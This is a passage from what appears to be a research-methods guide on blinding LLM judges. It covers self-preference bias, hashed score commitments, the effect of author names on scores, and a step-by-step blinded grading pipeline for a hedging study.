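The edits probably didn't work by making the answers worse. People who compared 500 answers before and after the edits saw no difference in quality, and judges reacted more to edits to their own answers than to edits to other models' answers. But the gains are small, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The edits can also make a judge less willing to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Across all cases, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points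 for DeepSeek-V3.

Changing two words reduced self-preference a little, but removing every difference in style increased it. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. With style no longer separating the two, the judge chose its own answer because it agreed with the content.

They checked this by pairing each model's choice with the other model's explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the correct choice when the explanation was in their own words, so style still affected their judgments. The two weaker judges became less accurate. A judge can therefore favour an answer for its style or for the opinion it expresses, and paraphrasing can remove only the first kind of bias. The baseline that Roytburg and colleagues proposed would attribute much of the second kind to question difficulty rather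 than self-preference. In a study of authorship, though, either kind can make the judge's own model look better than it is.

A simpler approach, which Mahbub and Feng also recommend, is to use a judge that isn't one of the models being compared. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of negotiations between language models, checked whether judges favoured models from their own company by comparing how different judges scored the same transcript. It found small effects that didn't change the rankings.

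A judge may also recognise which condition an answer came from, for example by a stock phrase that caution training taught the model. To check for this, the researcher can ask the judge to guess the condition of each answer from its text. If the judge does no better than chance, the text probably doesn't reveal the condition to that judge. A better result is harder to interpret, because the judge may be recognising the answers by their greater caution, which is what the researcher wants to measure. She should look for features that reveal the condition without making an answer more cautious, such as a fixed opening sentence, and remove them from a copy of the answers for the judge to score.

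### Proving that the judge was blind

Readers usually have to take a researcher's word that each answer's author was hidden from the judge. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose a protocol that fixes each score before anyone reveals who wrote the answer. It relies on a hash, a short code computed from data. The same data always produce the same code, but the only way to find the data from the code is to guess.

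The judge's software takes the score, adds a secret random string called a salt, and records the hash of the two on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Without the salt, anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matched. The author's identity is revealed only after the hash is on the ledger. The software then submits the score and the salt, and a program on the ledger computes the hash again. If someone had changed a 6 to a 7 after learning the author's name, the two hashes would differ.

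Committing a score proves when it was fixed, but not what the judge knew at the time. An operator could put the author's name in the prompt, or run the judge five times and commit only the score they liked best. Pardasani and Singh also acknowledge that a judge might recognise the author's style. Committing a hash of the complete prompts along with the scores, and publishing the prompts later, would at least let readers check them for names.

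Hashed predictions need an independent record of their date, though it doesn't have to be a blockchain. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* hashed its predictions in a private repository and acknowledges that readers can't verify the date.

To show why blinding matters, Pardasani and Singh had seven judges score answers to 58 questions with and without the author's name. They report that names made little difference on factual questions and more on politically sensitive ones. On questions about the international rivalry over computer chips, GLM 5.1 scored the model Sarvam M 7.00 points higher with its name shown (p = 0.025), and Qwen3 32B scored it 5.20 points higher (p = 0.043).

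The evidence for this pattern is weak. Across all 29 political and preference questions, GLM 5.1's gap shrank to 2.69 points and was no longer significant. Three of the 36 tests in the paper's two main tables have p-values below 0.05. If names had no effect and the tests were independent, three or more p-values would fall below 0.05 about 27% of the time. A name could plausibly matter more when there is no definite answer to check, but this pilot study can't establish that.

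### A working order for a grading pipeline

Suppose the researcher is running the hedging study with both the newly trained model and the ordinary one. She needs scores for correctness and for hedging, and could set up the grading like this:

1. List every field. Print one complete prompt exactly as the judge will receive it. Include file names, row numbers and anything the judge can open, since a folder called "caution_v2" reveals as much as a label.

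2. Justify each field. Next to it, write the part of the rubric that requires it. The correctness judge needs the question, the answer and the key. The hedging judge may need only the answer. If a field might help but might also bias the scores, grade a sample with and without it.

3. Remove or code everything else. Replace model names and conditions with random codes, a new one for each answer, and shuffle the order. Search the answers for places where a model names itself. Keep the originals, and store the list that links codes to conditions where neither the judges nor the people checking them can open it.

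4. Split the tasks. The judge with the key shouldn't see the condition, and the judge scoring hedging should see neither. *PieArena* divides its grading in a similar way. The judge that looks for lies receives each negotiator's private instructions, because it needs them to tell what is false. The other judge doesn't receive them, and neither judge learns which models are negotiating. Separate calls for separate qualities also limit the halo effect, and the people who provide calibration labels should get the same coded files as the judges.

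5. Freeze the answers and the method. *SGHA* (2026), a study of how well models find research problems, fixed all the outputs before any judge saw them. It also tried each judge on examples of known quality before the real scoring. *K-Bench* gives its judges read-only access to the files they grade. The researcher should also settle the prompt, the judge, the rules for excluding answers and the statistical test at this stage, while she can't yet see which choice favours her hypothesis.

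6. Score, then freeze the scores. Zhang and colleagues let their software add scores to the record but not overwrite them, which makes later tampering detectable. The researcher can publish a salted hash of the finished file somewhere that records the date.

7. Unblind. *SGHA* used the list linking outputs to methods only after scoring was complete. If the researcher finds a mistake in the grading after this point, she should regrade every answer under the corrected procedure and report both sets of results. Regrading only the answers that look wrong would let her knowledge of the condition back into the scores.
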